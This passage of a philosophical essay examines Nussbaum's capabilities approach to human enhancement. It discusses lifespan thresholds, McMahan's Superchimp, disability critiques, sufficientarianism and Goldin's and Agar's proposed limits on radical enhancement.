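The current average is the least attractive of the four. McMahan rejects a similar standard because we want to be able to say that nearly everyone was unfortunate when life for nearly everyone was nasty, brutish and short, and an average does not allow that. It also rewards governments for excluding people. Suppose that untreated people die at 80 and treated people at 150. If a tenth of the population gets the treatment, the average is 87, and if nine tenths get it, the average is 143. A government would therefore owe each untreated person seven extra years if it kept the treatment for a small elite, but 63 if it shared it widely.

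A threshold set at the best yet achieved avoids this fault, since a privileged group's success raises everyone's claim. However, the threshold rises late. The longest verified life lasted 122 years, and a person who started treatment at 60 would need another 90 years to show that it worked. Replacing "achieved" with "achievable" would remove the delay, but then nearly everyone alive would fall below the threshold on the day a laboratory discovered a treatment, before any society could respond.

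A fixed number of years is stable and affordable, and it would let a government concentrate on people who die at 50 without the target changing. But someone has to choose the number. Nussbaum is impatient with people who speak of "our allotted threescore years and ten" as though fate had set the figure, when it comes from ordinary human experience. An ancient Greek who chose the number from experience might have set it far too low.

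Nussbaum's theory supports the fourth reading, since she treats every level on the list as an ethical judgment. The wording of the item also supports it, because it mentions "dying prematurely", and a death is premature only in relation to something the person could reasonably have expected to do. Her usual test for a disputed entitlement is its effect on the rest of the list, and that test can be applied here. If people of 80 have finished their education, work and child-rearing, as they do now, and the treated ones spend another 70 years travelling and gardening, an untreated person misses a great deal but has probably had a complete life. If instead professional training lasts until 50, people have children at 70, and nobody under 90 is a serious candidate for public office, a person who dies at 80 never gets to take part on equal terms. In that society the level of the first item would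 rise, because affiliation and control over one's environment would otherwise be out of reach.

A poor person in the first society might still complain on other grounds. In Nussbaum's view, prolonging life for a few while neglecting the rest treats people as if they were of unequal worth. That complaint does not depend on what counts as a normal lifespan, so it could apply even if 80 years were enough for a dignified life.

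A disadvantage of the fourth reading is that interested parties make the judgment. Nussbaum (2006), in *The Moral Status of Animals*, warns that people's interest in protecting a comfortable way of life easily corrupts their sympathy, and that a theory of justice is needed to correct it. She was writing about people who eat meat, but people who expect to reach 150, and who would have to pay for everyone else to do the same, would have a similar motive for judging that 80 years is enough.

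### The wording of the other nine items

The full text of the list uses the word "human" in five items, but only the first uses it to set an amount. The item on senses, imagination and thought calls for people to use their minds in a "truly human" way, and the one on control over one's environment calls for them to be able to work "as a human being". Both phrases describe a manner of doing something. Nussbaum explains the first in terms of education and the second in terms of practical reason and mutual recognition, without mentioning typical performance. In the items on emotions and affiliation, "human" identifies whom people have relationships with. The item on other species sets no level either, though its title implies that the reader belongs to one species and not to the others.

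The items on bodily health, bodily integrity, practical reason and play do not mention the species. Bodily health still depends on it indirectly, because "good health" needs a standard, and Boorse's is the obvious candidate. On a statistical reading, if typical health improved, the level required for bodily health would rise along with the level required for life.

Enhancement directly affects two items, life and bodily health, because their wording refers to what is normal for human beings. It also affects parts of two more, affiliation and control over one's environment, because they involve comparisons with other people, in the references to equal worth and an "equal basis with others". Nothing in the wording of the remaining six makes the entitlement rise when people become more capable. A person's claim to be able to grieve, play or plan a life doesn't grow because someone else can do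 these things better.

### McMahan's Superchimp

McMahan's best-known argument against species norms starts by distinguishing a creature's level of well-being from whether the creature is unfortunate. A contented dog has a lower level of well-being than most people but is not unfortunate, whereas a human being at the dog's level would be. The usual explanation is what McMahan calls the Species Norm Account, which says that a creature is unfortunate if its well-being falls far below what the characteristic capacities of its species make possible.

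In 1996 he distinguished this account from Nussbaum's, but she has since moved towards it. *McMahan on Speciesism and Deprivation* (Grau 2015) quotes a 2004 essay in which she calls a severely disabled child's life tragic in a way that a chimpanzee's is not, and says that the species norm, "duly evaluated", is the benchmark for judging a creature's chances of flourishing.

McMahan imagines that scientists engineer a chimpanzee with the mental capacities of a normal ten-year-old child. After some years this "Superchimp" suffers brain damage, drops to the level of an ordinary chimpanzee, and lives contentedly among other chimpanzees. On the Species Norm Account, it is no worse off than they are, because it meets the norm for its species. McMahan thinks the Superchimp is plainly unfortunate, just as a child would be after the same loss.

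McMahan then supposes that the enhancement is heritable, and that the enhanced chimpanzees multiply until they outnumber the rest. The capacities normal for chimpanzees are now those of a ten-year-old child. On the species-norm account, the ordinary chimpanzees have become abnormal, and therefore unfortunate, though their lives are the same as before. McMahan calls this absurd. A defender of the account cannot reply that the enhanced animals are a new species, because then human beings with a heritable cognitive impairment would also be a separate species.

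Grau replies to the first case by making the species norm one standard among several. A believer in species norms can say that the damaged Superchimp has lost some of its earlier powers, but it has not lost the life characteristic of its kind, as a damaged child has. Grau replies to the second case that the conclusion isn't absurd. If human beings became far more intelligent, a child born among them with what is now ordinary intelligence would suffer a real deprivation. This would seem odd only if people had come to think of the enhanced as a different kind of being, though not necessarily a separate biological species. Grau adds that McMahan's own later theory allows one person to be compared with persons in general, so its standards would also shift if enough people were enhanced.

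Nussbaum's argument about language helps to decide between Grau and McMahan. Whether an ability is a frill depends on the community in which a creature lives. If the enhanced chimpanzees talk, trade and make plans together, and the ordinary ones have to live among them, then the ordinary ones need language, and Grau is right that they lack something important. If the ordinary chimpanzees live separately, their needs have not changed, and McMahan is right that they are not made unfortunate by the number of others who can talk. The example therefore counts against a species norm based on what most members can do, which is the version Boorse's statistics would supply, but not against one based on a shared way of life.

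McMahan's search for an alternative to species norms shows how hard they are to do without. If genetic enhancement is possible, comparing a creature's life with the best it could have had from birth makes every human being unfortunate, since everyone could have been born with greater powers. McMahan prefers to compare individuals with the highest capacities they have had or had the inborn potential to develop. On this view, enhancing one person raises only that person's standard, so someone who received greater powers and went on living exactly as before would be worse off. The view also implies that a baby severely impaired from conception is not unfortunate, but a baby left in the same state by an injury is. McMahan admits that this can seem arbitrary and that he cannot answer every objection to it.

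### Silvers and Stein on disability

McMahan argues that species norms misjudge who is badly off, while the philosopher Anita Silvers and the legal scholar Michael Ashley Stein worry about what such norms do to the people who fall short of them. In *Disability and the Social Contract*, their 2007 review of Nussbaum's *Frontiers of Justice*, they welcome much of the book. Nussbaum's theory would have condemned *Buck v. Bell*, the 1927 decision in which the US Supreme Court allowed Virginia to sterilise people it called feeble-minded. But they read her thresholds as species-typical, and they think such a standard invites stigma, because a society that identifies the good with having certain capabilities will find it hard to stay neutral about people who can't acquire them.

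The species norm may also put pressure on people to change. Once cochlear implants existed, deaf people were pressed to use them instead of sign-language interpreters, partly because the implants made them less of a burden on others. People who have had surgery to make them look more normal often do not think the result was worth it. Nussbaum leaves everyone free to refuse, but Silvers and Stein expect that people who refuse will be blamed for their limitations.

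Nussbaum's reply must rest on the two-part structure. A person who never reaches the threshold still has full dignity, because dignity depends on having some human capacity, not on having all ten capabilities. The shortfall is in the person's life and gives them a claim on society. Since the goal is capability, a deaf woman who prefers to sign has done nothing wrong, and her government should see that she can take part in public life by signing. This is a good answer to the charge that the theory ranks people, though passages in *Frontiers of Justice* make it harder to give. Nussbaum says there that a flourishing human life is out of the question for Sesha Kittay, a woman with cerebral palsy and severe intellectual disabilities who loves music and returns her parents' hugs. The reply is weaker against the point about pressure, because that pressure comes from neighbours, employers and insurers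 and would exist whatever Nussbaum argued.

Silvers and Stein also argue that a threshold does not secure equal opportunity. Amy Rowley, a deaf schoolgirl in New York State, was an excellent lip-reader and did better than the average pupil, but she understood only about half of what was said in class. In 1982 the Supreme Court ruled that her school did not have to provide an interpreter, since she was already benefiting adequately from her education. Silvers and Stein believe that Nussbaum's theory would support the ruling, because Amy was above the threshold. A richer society could raise the threshold for everyone and still give hearing children a better chance than deaf ones to go beyond it.

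Nussbaum could answer that the threshold is a minimum and that other principles of justice apply above it. She could also appeal to the item on affiliation, which calls for the social bases of self-respect and for treatment as a person of equal worth. A school where one child can hear the whole lesson and another only half of it does not obviously provide these. The answer fits the spirit of the theory better than its text, because the 2008 version of the affiliation item rules out discrimination on the basis of race, sex, sexual orientation, ethnicity, caste, religion and national origin, but does not mention disability.

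Both complaints would apply to many more people if medicine raised the norm. If our ethical judgment of a normal lifespan rose to 150 years, a healthy woman content to live to 80 would be in the same position as the deaf woman who turns down an implant. Nussbaum would defend her right to refuse life extension, but her friends and employer might still ask why she was throwing away nearly half her life.

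## Securing the species-typical level as what is owed

Suppose everyone agreed on how high to set each threshold on Nussbaum's list, including how many years make a life of normal length. One simple view of enhancement would then treat the species norm as a floor. Society must bring every person up to those thresholds, and justice demands nothing more. People could still buy enhancements, or vote to pay for them, but going without them would not be an injustice.

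The fullest defence of a view like this is in *From Chance to Choice*, a book about genetics and justice by Buchanan, Brock, Daniels and Wikler (2000). In the third chapter, "Genes, Justice, and Human Nature", they ask whether a right to health care covers genetic enhancement as well as the treatment and prevention of disease. They conclude that society should treat genetic defects that leave people below a threshold of basic human abilities, but that in most cases it does not owe anyone an improvement above that threshold.

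### From equal opportunity to a threshold

For most of history, nobody could change the genes a person was born with. Theories of justice therefore treated inborn talent as luck and asked how society should compensate people who had less of it. If doctors could alter genes, a lack of talent might become an injustice that society had failed to correct. Arneson, in *Is Moral Theory Perplexed by New Genetic Technology?*, thinks the four authors exaggerate how new this is. Schools and vaccines already change people's traits to improve their prospects, and gene therapy would be another way to do so.

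Nussbaum (2002), in *Genética y Justicia*, a Spanish essay that grew out of her December 2000 review of the book in *The New Republic*, explains how the four authors arrive at a threshold. They start with two conceptions of equal opportunity. In the first, talents are part of the person, and society may tax talented people to help others but has no reason to redistribute talent itself. In the second, more radical one, talents are resources that nobody deserves, so a society that learned to equalise them would apparently have to do so through genetic engineering on a huge scale.

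The four authors avoid this result by appealing to value pluralism, meaning citizens' different religions and ideals. People who disagree about the purpose of life also disagree about what an ideally capable person would be like, and a government that designed children to fit one ideal would disrespect everyone who held another. It can avoid this objection only by promoting abilities that are useful in almost any plan of life, and only up to a basic level. The radical conception therefore demands roughly what the other one does.

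Farrelly (2004), in *The Genetic Difference Principle*, reports another of the book's arguments against equalising talent. Which traits count as assets depends on how a society organises its work. Farming societies value different traits from societies where most jobs require a computer. If a government gave every embryo an equal share of the traits that employers want today, those traits might lose their value before the children grew up.

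Daniels's theory of health care describes what people can claim below the threshold. He starts from John Rawls's principle of fair equality of opportunity, under which people with the same native talent and the same ambition should have the same chance of getting a good position. Disease and disability narrow the range of lives that a person with given talents could reasonably pursue, and the purpose of health care is to restore that range as far as possible. A fair health plan would therefore cover any genetic defect that significantly reduces normal functioning, whether doctors treat it in the womb or after birth. It would not have to make anyone more talented. (The four authors also suggest that some enhancements might deserve a legal ban, which is a separate claim about what people may do.)

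### Two equally short people

The four authors themselves raise a difficult case for the line between treatment and enhancement. One person is short because a genetic tumour stops the pituitary gland from working properly, and another is just as short because both parents are short. Both conditions have a genetic cause and lead to unhappiness and discrimination.

*Human Growth Hormone and the Measure of Man* (Fox 2005) gives a more detailed version, adapted from a 1990 article by David Allen and Norman Fost. Nate and Carl are both nine years old and three standard deviations below the average height for their age, and doctors expect each to reach five feet as an adult. Nate has a brain tumour that has left him deficient in growth hormone. Carl produces a normal amount and is short because his parents are. Injections of synthetic hormone add two to four inches to a child's expected height,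 whatever the cause of the shortness.

On Daniels's account, Nate has a claim to the injections and Carl does not. The guest editorial *Ethical Issues in Enhancement* explains that a condition's medical cause, not the amount of suffering, makes treatment necessary. By the same rule, a woman who has lost a breast can claim reconstruction, but a healthy woman cannot claim enlargement. The editorial admits that there is something "morally arbitrary" about helping people disadvantaged by disease but not people whose disadvantages are normal, yet it defends the distinction as good enough for deciding what a health plan should cover.

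Arneson thinks the case is a much more serious problem. In his view, illness matters because it makes people's lives go worse. If shortness does the same and costs the same to treat, he sees no principled reason to help only one boy. He accepts that laws need rough rules that officials can apply, but he wants those rules to reflect how badly off people are.

One possible reply is that Nate's condition affects more than his height. Fox points out that a shortage of growth hormone can also affect the kidneys, blood pressure and sexual development. This gives Nate a stronger claim than Carl, but it does not show that Carl has none. Fox's point that the value of height is relative is stronger. In July 2003, the US Food and Drug Administration allowed companies to promote growth hormone for healthy children in roughly the shortest 1 percent. If all those children grew by three inches, other children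 would become the shortest 1 percent and qualify. If everyone took the hormone, people would eventually be as unequal in height as before, after years of 12 to 14 injections a week at $10,000 to $20,000 a year.

Nussbaum's list leads to a different answer from Daniels's theory, although in her review she treats the book's "normal functioning" and her own basic capabilities as much the same threshold. Height is not on her list. Someone using it to decide what Nate and Carl can claim would ask whether each boy can move around freely, find work and live with others as an equal, whatever the cause of his shortness. If teasing and prejudiced employers pushed both boys below the threshold for affiliation, both would have a claim to a remedy. The remedy need not be hormones, since laws against discrimination might help both boys and other short people.

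Daniels's standard can also give strange results for people who rely on equipment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry asks whether powered wheelchairs should stop at the distance where a person on foot would get tired, so as not to enhance their users. Under a capability standard, the chair is meant to let its user get around and take part in things, so there is no reason for that limit.

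### Nussbaum's review and her daughter

Nussbaum accepts the book's main conclusion. She agrees with using a basic set of common human abilities as the threshold for genetic medicine and protecting the variety of people's life plans above that threshold, and she says she has no better proposal. Her complaint about the theory itself is that it uses the language of capabilities without properly assessing the capabilities approach.

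Nussbaum is much less comfortable with what parents would do. A kind parent knows that a clumsy boy or a girl with an unfashionable figure will suffer for it, and might alter the child's genes to prevent this. If enough parents did so, the country would fill with muscular men and large-breasted women, and she wonders where its artists and intellectuals would come from. In her view, many people become thinkers because they were bad at what their classmates admired.

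Nussbaum's own daughter was born with a perceptual and motor impairment, which Nussbaum assumes for the sake of argument was genetic. The girl could read at two but could not tie her shoelaces until she was eight, and she put up with mockery all her life. Nussbaum thinks the impairment was serious enough to fall below the book's threshold, and that any decent mother would have chosen to correct it before birth. Looking back, though, she would not have wanted a different daughter, or even the same one "fixed", because her daughter's funny and fiercely independent character was inseparable from those struggles. When her daughter heard what the book recommended, she said its authors would have liked her never to have been born. Nussbaum concedes that this is true in a sense, but asks who would refuse the chance to spare their children such suffering.

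Nussbaum also considers how the four authors would answer her, which is that many injustices produce wise and interesting people. The hero of E. M. Forster's novel *Maurice* would have been a dull stockbroker if he had not been gay in a society that despised gay men, but nobody would preserve homophobia to make stockbrokers more interesting. Nussbaum agrees, but she worries that people fight some prejudices and not others. Society has begun to combat homophobia instead of trying to eliminate homosexuality, but she does not trust it to combat prejudice against people who are short or uncoordinated. She expects parents to change the child instead.

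Nussbaum objects here to how people would use a floor, not to the floor itself. She thinks parents anxious for a normal child are poor judges of which abilities belong in the basic set, because they tend to find more and more traits abnormal. She recommends a public culture that treats many supposed disabilities as valuable forms of human life, so that parents think twice. She does not recommend a ban on the treatments the four authors have in mind.

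But her daughter's case raises a harder problem, because the impairment was below the threshold. Nussbaum's theory protects an adult's choice to refuse help in reaching the threshold, but an unborn child cannot refuse, and correcting a defect before birth gives the child a functioning, not just the option of having it. For children, then, securing the threshold means making them more alike. This is justified only if the abilities are worth the loss of variety, which is plausible for sight but much less so for tying shoelaces.

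### Whether reaching the threshold is enough

The view that justice requires only that everyone reach a threshold is usually called sufficientarianism. Farrelly points out that its supporters would not object in principle to a law that let only rich people buy genetic enhancements, as long as the law did not slow the effort to bring everyone else up to the minimum.

Nussbaum does not go this far. She describes her theory as partial, meaning that it sets out the minimum that justice requires, not the whole of justice. The legal scholar Mark Stein (2009), in his utilitarian critique *Nussbaum*, finds that she gives claims below the threshold absolute priority over claims above it and has no principle for settling conflicts between people above it. Her theory therefore gives no grounds to condemn or approve of a society in which everyone reaches the threshold and a few people are ten times as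 capable as the rest. She may still object to particular effects, as she does when the rich prolong their lives while ignoring people who die young.

Paula Casal's *Why Sufficiency Is Not Enough* (2007) divides sufficientarianism into a positive thesis, that it matters a great deal for people to have enough, and a negative thesis, that no further principle of distribution applies once they do. Casal finds the positive thesis much easier to defend, and argues that concern for sufficiency should supplement principles such as equality instead of replacing them. The claim that a superintelligence would owe people the species-typical level and nothing more requires the negative thesis, but Nussbaum's theory includes only the positive one.

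Papaioannou (2013), in *New life sciences innovation and distributive justice*, suggests a reason for accepting something like the negative thesis. On this reading of Sen, genetic technologies should bring everyone to a baseline of basic capabilities, and people are responsible for what they choose above it. This reasoning works for someone who turned down an enhancement they could have had, but not for someone who couldn't afford one, or whose parents couldn't, because that person made no choice.

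Arneson objects to thresholds altogether. He thinks well-being rises continuously, with no point at which further gains stop mattering, and that giving absolute priority to people below any threshold leads to absurd decisions. Suppose the threshold for life is 80 years. A hospital can keep one patient alive from 78 to 79, or spend the same money to give a thousand people who would die at 80 another ten healthy years each. Absolute priority favours one year for the one patient over 10,000 years for the others.

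Arneson prefers prioritarianism, the view that a benefit counts for more the worse off its recipient is. On this view, a year for the patient who would die at 78 counts for somewhat more than a year for any one of the people who would die at 80, but not 10,000 times more. Prioritarianism does not distinguish between treatment and enhancement, so an enhancement for someone with a bad life can take precedence over a treatment for someone with a very good one. Its drawback, as Arneson admits, is that it does not specify how much extra weight to give the worse off.

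Farrelly's own principle is also prioritarian. It requires genetic inequalities to be "to the greatest reasonable benefit of the least advantaged", where "reasonable" allows for the cost of everything else a government has to do. Papaioannou replies that it is hard to know who is genetically least advantaged, since genes affect people's lives only in combination with their surroundings. Nussbaum's list is easier to apply in this respect, because an official can find out whether a woman can read or travel safely without knowing about her genes.

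Sufficientarians can avoid the absurd result in the hospital example by giving strong but not absolute priority to people below the threshold. But they must then accept that benefits above the threshold have some moral weight, because otherwise nothing could outweigh the claims of people below it. And if those benefits have weight, it is hard to see why people could never have a claim to them when providing them takes almost no resources.

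### Gurcan and Resnik on what people can claim today

An exchange in 2025 revisited whether society owes people therapies but not enhancements. Gurcan (2025), in *Moral Permissibility and Desert in the Therapy-Enhancement Distinction*, rejects the common rule that therapies are always permissible and enhancements never are. A person's idea of a good life may include enhancement, and a state that respects different such ideas should not rule it out in advance. Gurcan therefore calls enhancements conditionally permissible, meaning people may use them once society has dealt with problems such as unequal access and pressure on those who decline.

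Gurcan still sees a moral difference between therapy and enhancement. Society owes people therapies because therapies let them cooperate and compete with others. It does not owe them enhancements "at this stage", because a cure for illness is more likely to make someone's life go well than an enhancement is. Existing institutions can also handle the problems that therapies cause, but not yet those that enhancements cause. These reasons concern present circumstances, which Gurcan accepts could change. For example, Gurcan thinks the state would owe people a safe genetic enhancement that gave them lifelong immunity from a disease, if society agreed that this was a benefit.

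The bioethicist David Resnik, whose earlier work Gurcan builds on, replied in the same journal with *Human Nature and Human Enhancement* (2025). He argues that genetic enhancement would worry people even if it raised no questions of social justice, and that a concept of human nature may help to mark the boundary. If he is right, making enhancements cheap and available to all would not remove the worry. But anyone relying on this worry would first have to show that a given enhancement was wrong. The worry could not explain why people had no claim to a harmless enhancement that they wanted and that cost next to nothing.

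### If a superintelligence made enhancement cheap

Most arguments for stopping at the species-typical level were made when medicine was expensive. Farrelly stresses that no government can protect people from everything, so money spent on genes can't be spent on schools, food or unemployment benefit. The four authors reject the more demanding versions of equal opportunity partly because they would cost so much to implement that everyone might end up worse off. Gurcan's point that therapies are more likely than enhancements to benefit people is also an argument about where to spend limited resources. If a superintelligence could develop safe enhancements quickly and produce them for almost nothing, these arguments would be much weaker. They would still be good reasons to help people below the threshold first, since even a very capable system might need years to reach everyone.

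Scarcity also affects how high the threshold is set. Stein notes that Nussbaum wants each threshold set with an eye to the other capabilities and not at a "utopian or unrealistic" level, and that she lets it vary somewhat between societies. Nussbaum considers cost when setting the level, but not when deciding whether society must meet it. If a life of 150 years became cheap, a threshold of 150 would no longer be unrealistic. This would remove one objection to raising the threshold, though someone would still have to argue that a shorter life now fell short of human dignity. The four authors allow for a similar change in their own standard, since they think people might come to classify any correctable genetic condition that seriously damages equality as a disease.

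Other reasons for stopping do not depend on cost. The strongest is pluralism, since people would still disagree about what an ideal human being is like even if enhancements were free. This is a powerful argument against a government that designs everyone to the same plan, but a weaker one against a government that offers adults a choice of enhancements. It is weaker still when the enhancement would be useful in almost any life, as immunity from disease would be. The four authors limited justice to such all-purpose abilities, and only up to a basic level. Pluralism explains why the abilities must be all-purpose, but it is a poorer explanation of the basic level, because healthy years beyond 80 would be useful to a person whether they wanted to pray, farm or write novels.

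Whether fairness supports giving everyone an enhancement depends on the kind of benefit. If people benefit only by having more than others, as with height, giving it to everyone is pointless even if it is free. Fairness is no reason to withhold a benefit that doesn't depend on what others have, such as freedom from pain, and it is a reason to offer that benefit to everyone else if some people have already bought it.

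Respect for difference would matter more if enhancement were cheap. Fox asks readers to imagine parents in the segregated American South who could lighten their black child's skin. They might act out of love and still strengthen the prejudice they were trying to escape. At present, some people don't have to explain why they haven't changed themselves or their children, because such treatments are expensive. If the treatments were free, that excuse would disappear, and the conformity that Nussbaum fears would be easier to enforce.

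Cheap accommodation would also weaken one argument for bringing people up to the norm. According to Nussbaum, the four authors reject the case for preserving deafness partly because adapting society adequately to deaf people would be extremely expensive, and they ask why everyone should pay because some parents value deaf culture. A superintelligence could interpret every conversation into sign language at almost no cost. Deaf people would still miss some things, such as music, and the four authors think deafness would be a disadvantage in any world remotely like ours. But a deaf couple who wanted a deaf child would no longer be asking their neighbours for much money, so the argument would have to rest on what the child would lose.

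## Using the list to forbid some enhancements

A floor doesn't limit how far above it people can go, so some opponents of enhancement want the species norm to serve as a ceiling too. Society could then block changes that take people too far from a human form of life. *Human Nature and the Transhuman* (Goldin 2026, *Journal of Medicine and Philosophy*) is the most direct attempt to find such a limit in Nussbaum's approach. Goldin, who calls himself "a kind of bioconservative", opposes much of transhumanism, the movement to use technology to turn human nature into something better. He knows that Nussbaum is an unlikely ally because she is a prominent critic of bioconservatives.

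### Why Goldin rejects fear and disgust as guides

Goldin wants a limit that citizens with different religions and philosophies could accept. He therefore sets aside the traditional natural-law argument, which holds that living things have built-in purposes and that thwarting them is wrong. Since Descartes, many philosophers have doubted that anyone could know such purposes. Biology doesn't supply a boundary either, because species shade into one another genetically and biologists disagree about how to separate them. A future cyborg might descend from us through equally small steps and consider itself human.

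The philosopher Hans Jonas tried to find the boundary through emotion. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1984), he proposed a "heuristics of fear", in which people picture what their descendants might become and notice when they recoil. Jonas thought the recoil came before any theory, and that people learn what they value by imagining its loss. Goldin observes that people aren't frightened by someone with an artificial heart, but are frightened by someone whose brain is wirelessly linked to other brains or to an AI system.

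According to *Technology, Philosophy, and Faith* in the Claremont Review of Books, Jonas held that nobody may ever gamble with the existence or essence of humanity as a whole. The historian Michael Bess has asked why every mood-altering drug should lead to the drugged contentment of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. Goldin thinks Jonas would answer that the mere possibility is frightening enough to forbid them all. Such a rule could forbid many harmless treatments.

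The American bioethicist Leon Kass built on Jonas but relied on disgust at what people can already see or picture. In *The Wisdom of Repugnance*, Kass (1998) argued for a ban on human cloning and placed the burden of argument on anyone who dismisses widespread repugnance as timidity or superstition. In *Reasons, Reflection, and Repugnance*, McConnell and Kennett (2016) note that he also felt repugnance at in vitro fertilisation, and presume he would extend the argument to many enhancement technologies.

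Goldin rejects Kass's reliance on repugnance because repugnance has misled people before. Not long ago, many people felt the same repugnance at interracial marriage, and a racist could have used Kass's reasoning to conclude that such marriages destroyed something precious. Nussbaum thinks disgust evolved to keep people away from rotting and dangerous things and easily attaches to people who seem different. Disgust shows what people fear, and that fear may be mistaken.

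Goldin is kinder to Jonas, since nobody can have a social prejudice against beings who don't exist yet. This is a little too generous, because horror at a future of brain implants could easily come from discomfort with disabled people who use devices now. Goldin still sees no reason to trust gut feelings about unfamiliar technology, so he looks for a better method.

### The test and its cases

He finds it in Nussbaum's early essays, where she too imagines strange lives and asks which of them people could recognise as human. Goldin calls her argument "deeply parallel" to Kass's, but Kass consults his own reactions, while Nussbaum asks what people in many cultures have valued. Societies condemn particular ways of loving or playing, but they agree that people should be able to love and play in some way. One person's distaste for a practice therefore can't remove a capability from the list. Goldin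 describes this as an empirical study, which is generous because the method relies so heavily on stories and argument.

Goldin proposes that once people have agreed on the basic capabilities, society should prevent any proposed change that would destroy one of them. He uses Nussbaum's ten items as an illustration, without defending them in particular. This test concerns what a change takes away, so by itself it doesn't limit how strong, clever or long-lived anyone may become.

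Goldin's clearest case is a cybernetic hive mind, something like the Borg, the collective in *Star Trek* whose members share a single mind. The members could no longer experience and produce works of their own choice, which the list includes under senses, imagination and thought. They would also lose practical reason, affiliation and control over their environment. Danaher and Petersen, in *In Defence of the Hivemind Society*, reply that such a society could be desirable and could enable "a form of sentient flourishing". But Nussbaum's list describes what each person can do, so flourishing that belonged only to the collective would not satisfy it. Their reply is stronger for looser arrangements, such as two friends who link their senses for an afternoon and then disconnect, because the friends would still have all ten capabilities.

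Goldin welcomes drugs and surgery that adjust the emotions when they help a patient reach emotional balance, but objects when they make someone immune to every unpleasant emotion. The emotions item on Nussbaum's list includes grief, longing and justified anger, so a person who could feel only contentment would have lost part of that capability.

He is less sure about engineered super-athletes, saying only that they "perhaps" threaten sport as we know it and so the capability of play. Yet if genetically altered runners won every Olympic medal, children could still race each other across a field. Computers have played chess better than any human since the late 1990s, and people still enjoy the game. Ordinary athletes would lose their chance of winning, but that chance is not a central capability.

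Prosthetic limbs and brain-computer interfaces that treat aphasia (loss of language after brain damage) pass easily because they restore abilities that the list protects. By the same reasoning, an artificial leg that let someone run faster than a natural leg would also pass.

The interfaces, however, reveal a problem with the wording of Goldin's verdict on the hive mind. He would prevent any advance that makes "significant strides in that direction", and an implant that decodes speech for a patient with aphasia could be a significant stride toward linking minds. If society judges devices by where they might lead, it may have to ban the treatment. Judging them by what they do to their users would allow the treatment, but society couldn't act until a device actually threatened a capability. The second reading fits Nussbaum's approach better, because she always asks what a person is able to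 do.

### Agar's argument from human values

The philosopher Nicholas Agar defends a limit on enhancement without using a list. In *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014), he supports moderate enhancement and rejects radical enhancement. Blackford's *Destiny and Desire* (2021) reports the benchmarks from an earlier book of Agar's: the intellect of Albert Einstein, the speed of Usain Bolt and the lifespan of Jeanne Calment, who lived to 122. Radical enhancement would take people far beyond all three.

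Agar's main question is whether enhancement would be good for the person who receives it. Philosopher John Danaher's post *The Objective and Anthropocentric Ideals of Enhancement* (2014), on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, explains that Agar contrasts two ideals. On the objective ideal, which many transhumanists accept, more of a good capacity never makes a life worse. On the anthropocentric ideal, the benefit can rise and then fall, so 100 extra IQ points might improve someone's life while 500 might damage it. The benefit can fall because a capacity is valuable in two ways. Skill at chess can win prize money, and it also lets a player enjoy working out a strategy. A chip that won every game might bring in more money but take away that enjoyment.

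Agar supports this with an idea he calls veridical engagement, the ability to imagine an activity more or less accurately. Amateurs can follow Garry Kasparov's notes on his games because Kasparov once played at their level. Nobody can imagine thinking like Deep Blue, the computer that beat Kasparov in 1997 by examining 200 million positions a second. Fans cared when Haile Gebrselassie ran a marathon in just under 2 hours and 4 minutes in 2008. Agar expects them to care less about runners with oxygen-carrying robots in their blood, who might need a 262-mile race to test them.

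In *Veridical Engagement and Radical Enhancement* (2014), Danaher objects that this describes what people happen to find interesting and does not show what they ought to value. Danaher also finds it easy to imagine the super-marathon by combining the experience of sprinting with that of running for a long time. A very long life might be easy to imagine in the same way, as more of what people already have.

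Agar's second argument is about identity. As Danaher sets it out in *Radical Enhancement and Perpetual Childhood* (2014), memories connect the stages of a person's life, and people reconstruct those memories with whatever mental powers they have at the time. Agar's worry, as Brennan explains in *Weak transhumanism* (2023), is that someone with vastly greater powers might find their earlier life too dull to remember, which would in effect kill off the earlier self. The review of *Truly Human Enhancement* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews calls this speculative psychology and suggests that an enhancement might strengthen memory as well.

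Goldin finds Agar's position promising but thinks it lacks a criterion. "Far beyond the human range" leaves open how far is too far, so Agar also counts a change as radical if it makes people reject the way they used to value their experiences. Agar's example is *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, a film in which aliens replace people with copies that keep their memories but no longer love or hope. Goldin objects that religious conversion and growing up can also overturn what a person values, and few people think either should be forbidden. Agar replies that children look forward to outgrowing their toys. But an atheist would hardly look forward to finding God, and a child bored by piano scales may not welcome the change in musical taste they eventually bring. Goldin concludes that only an account of human nature can separate good transformations from bad ones.

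Agar (2014), in *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles*, gives a fuller answer about growing up. Adults have rational capacities that children lack, which give the adult self authority over the child's choices. An enhanced self would have the same authority over people who expect to become enhanced, but not over people who don't. Those who don't may keep their love for a spouse or for Jane Austen's novels, whatever a cleverer being would think of it. This argument defends people who want to stay as they are, but it would protect fewer people if a superintelligence made radical enhancement so ordinary that most people expected to have it. It also does not help with conversion, because a convert need not become more rational.

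Brennan proposes a way around Agar's worries. If each generation moderately improves on the last, people could eventually reach powers that we would call radical without anyone experiencing a radical change. This requires that each person's enhancements be moderate compared with a baseline measured at the age of two or later, and that some come before birth or in early childhood. Agar anticipates the general idea in his letter, where he compares it to dementia, which is frightening when it comes suddenly but also worth resisting when it comes slowly. The comparison shows that a bad outcome doesn't become good because people reach it gradually, but it doesn't show that radical enhancement is a bad outcome for people who grew up with nearly the same powers.

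Agar himself doesn't claim that it would be. He writes in the letter that there is "nothing objectively inferior about being posthuman", only that his own values make it the wrong choice for him. That is advice to people who share his values, and it can't justify stopping those who don't. In his book he also makes the moral argument that greatly enhanced "post-persons" might have a higher moral status and so be permitted to sacrifice ordinary people, but the danger there comes from how the enhanced would treat others.

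Agar (2025), in *How going to space changes the debate about radical human enhancement*, partly retracts his earlier claims and accepts that people who settle in space will need radical enhancement to survive and thrive. If ordinary bodies could not stay healthy on Mars, a ceiling fixed at the present human range would prevent settlers from reaching Nussbaum's threshold for bodily health.

### What a list of minimums can forbid

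A woman who can see ultraviolet light or remember every conversation has not lost any of the capabilities on Nussbaum's list, so her enhancement does not violate the list. It would do so only if it took away one of those capabilities from her or someone else.

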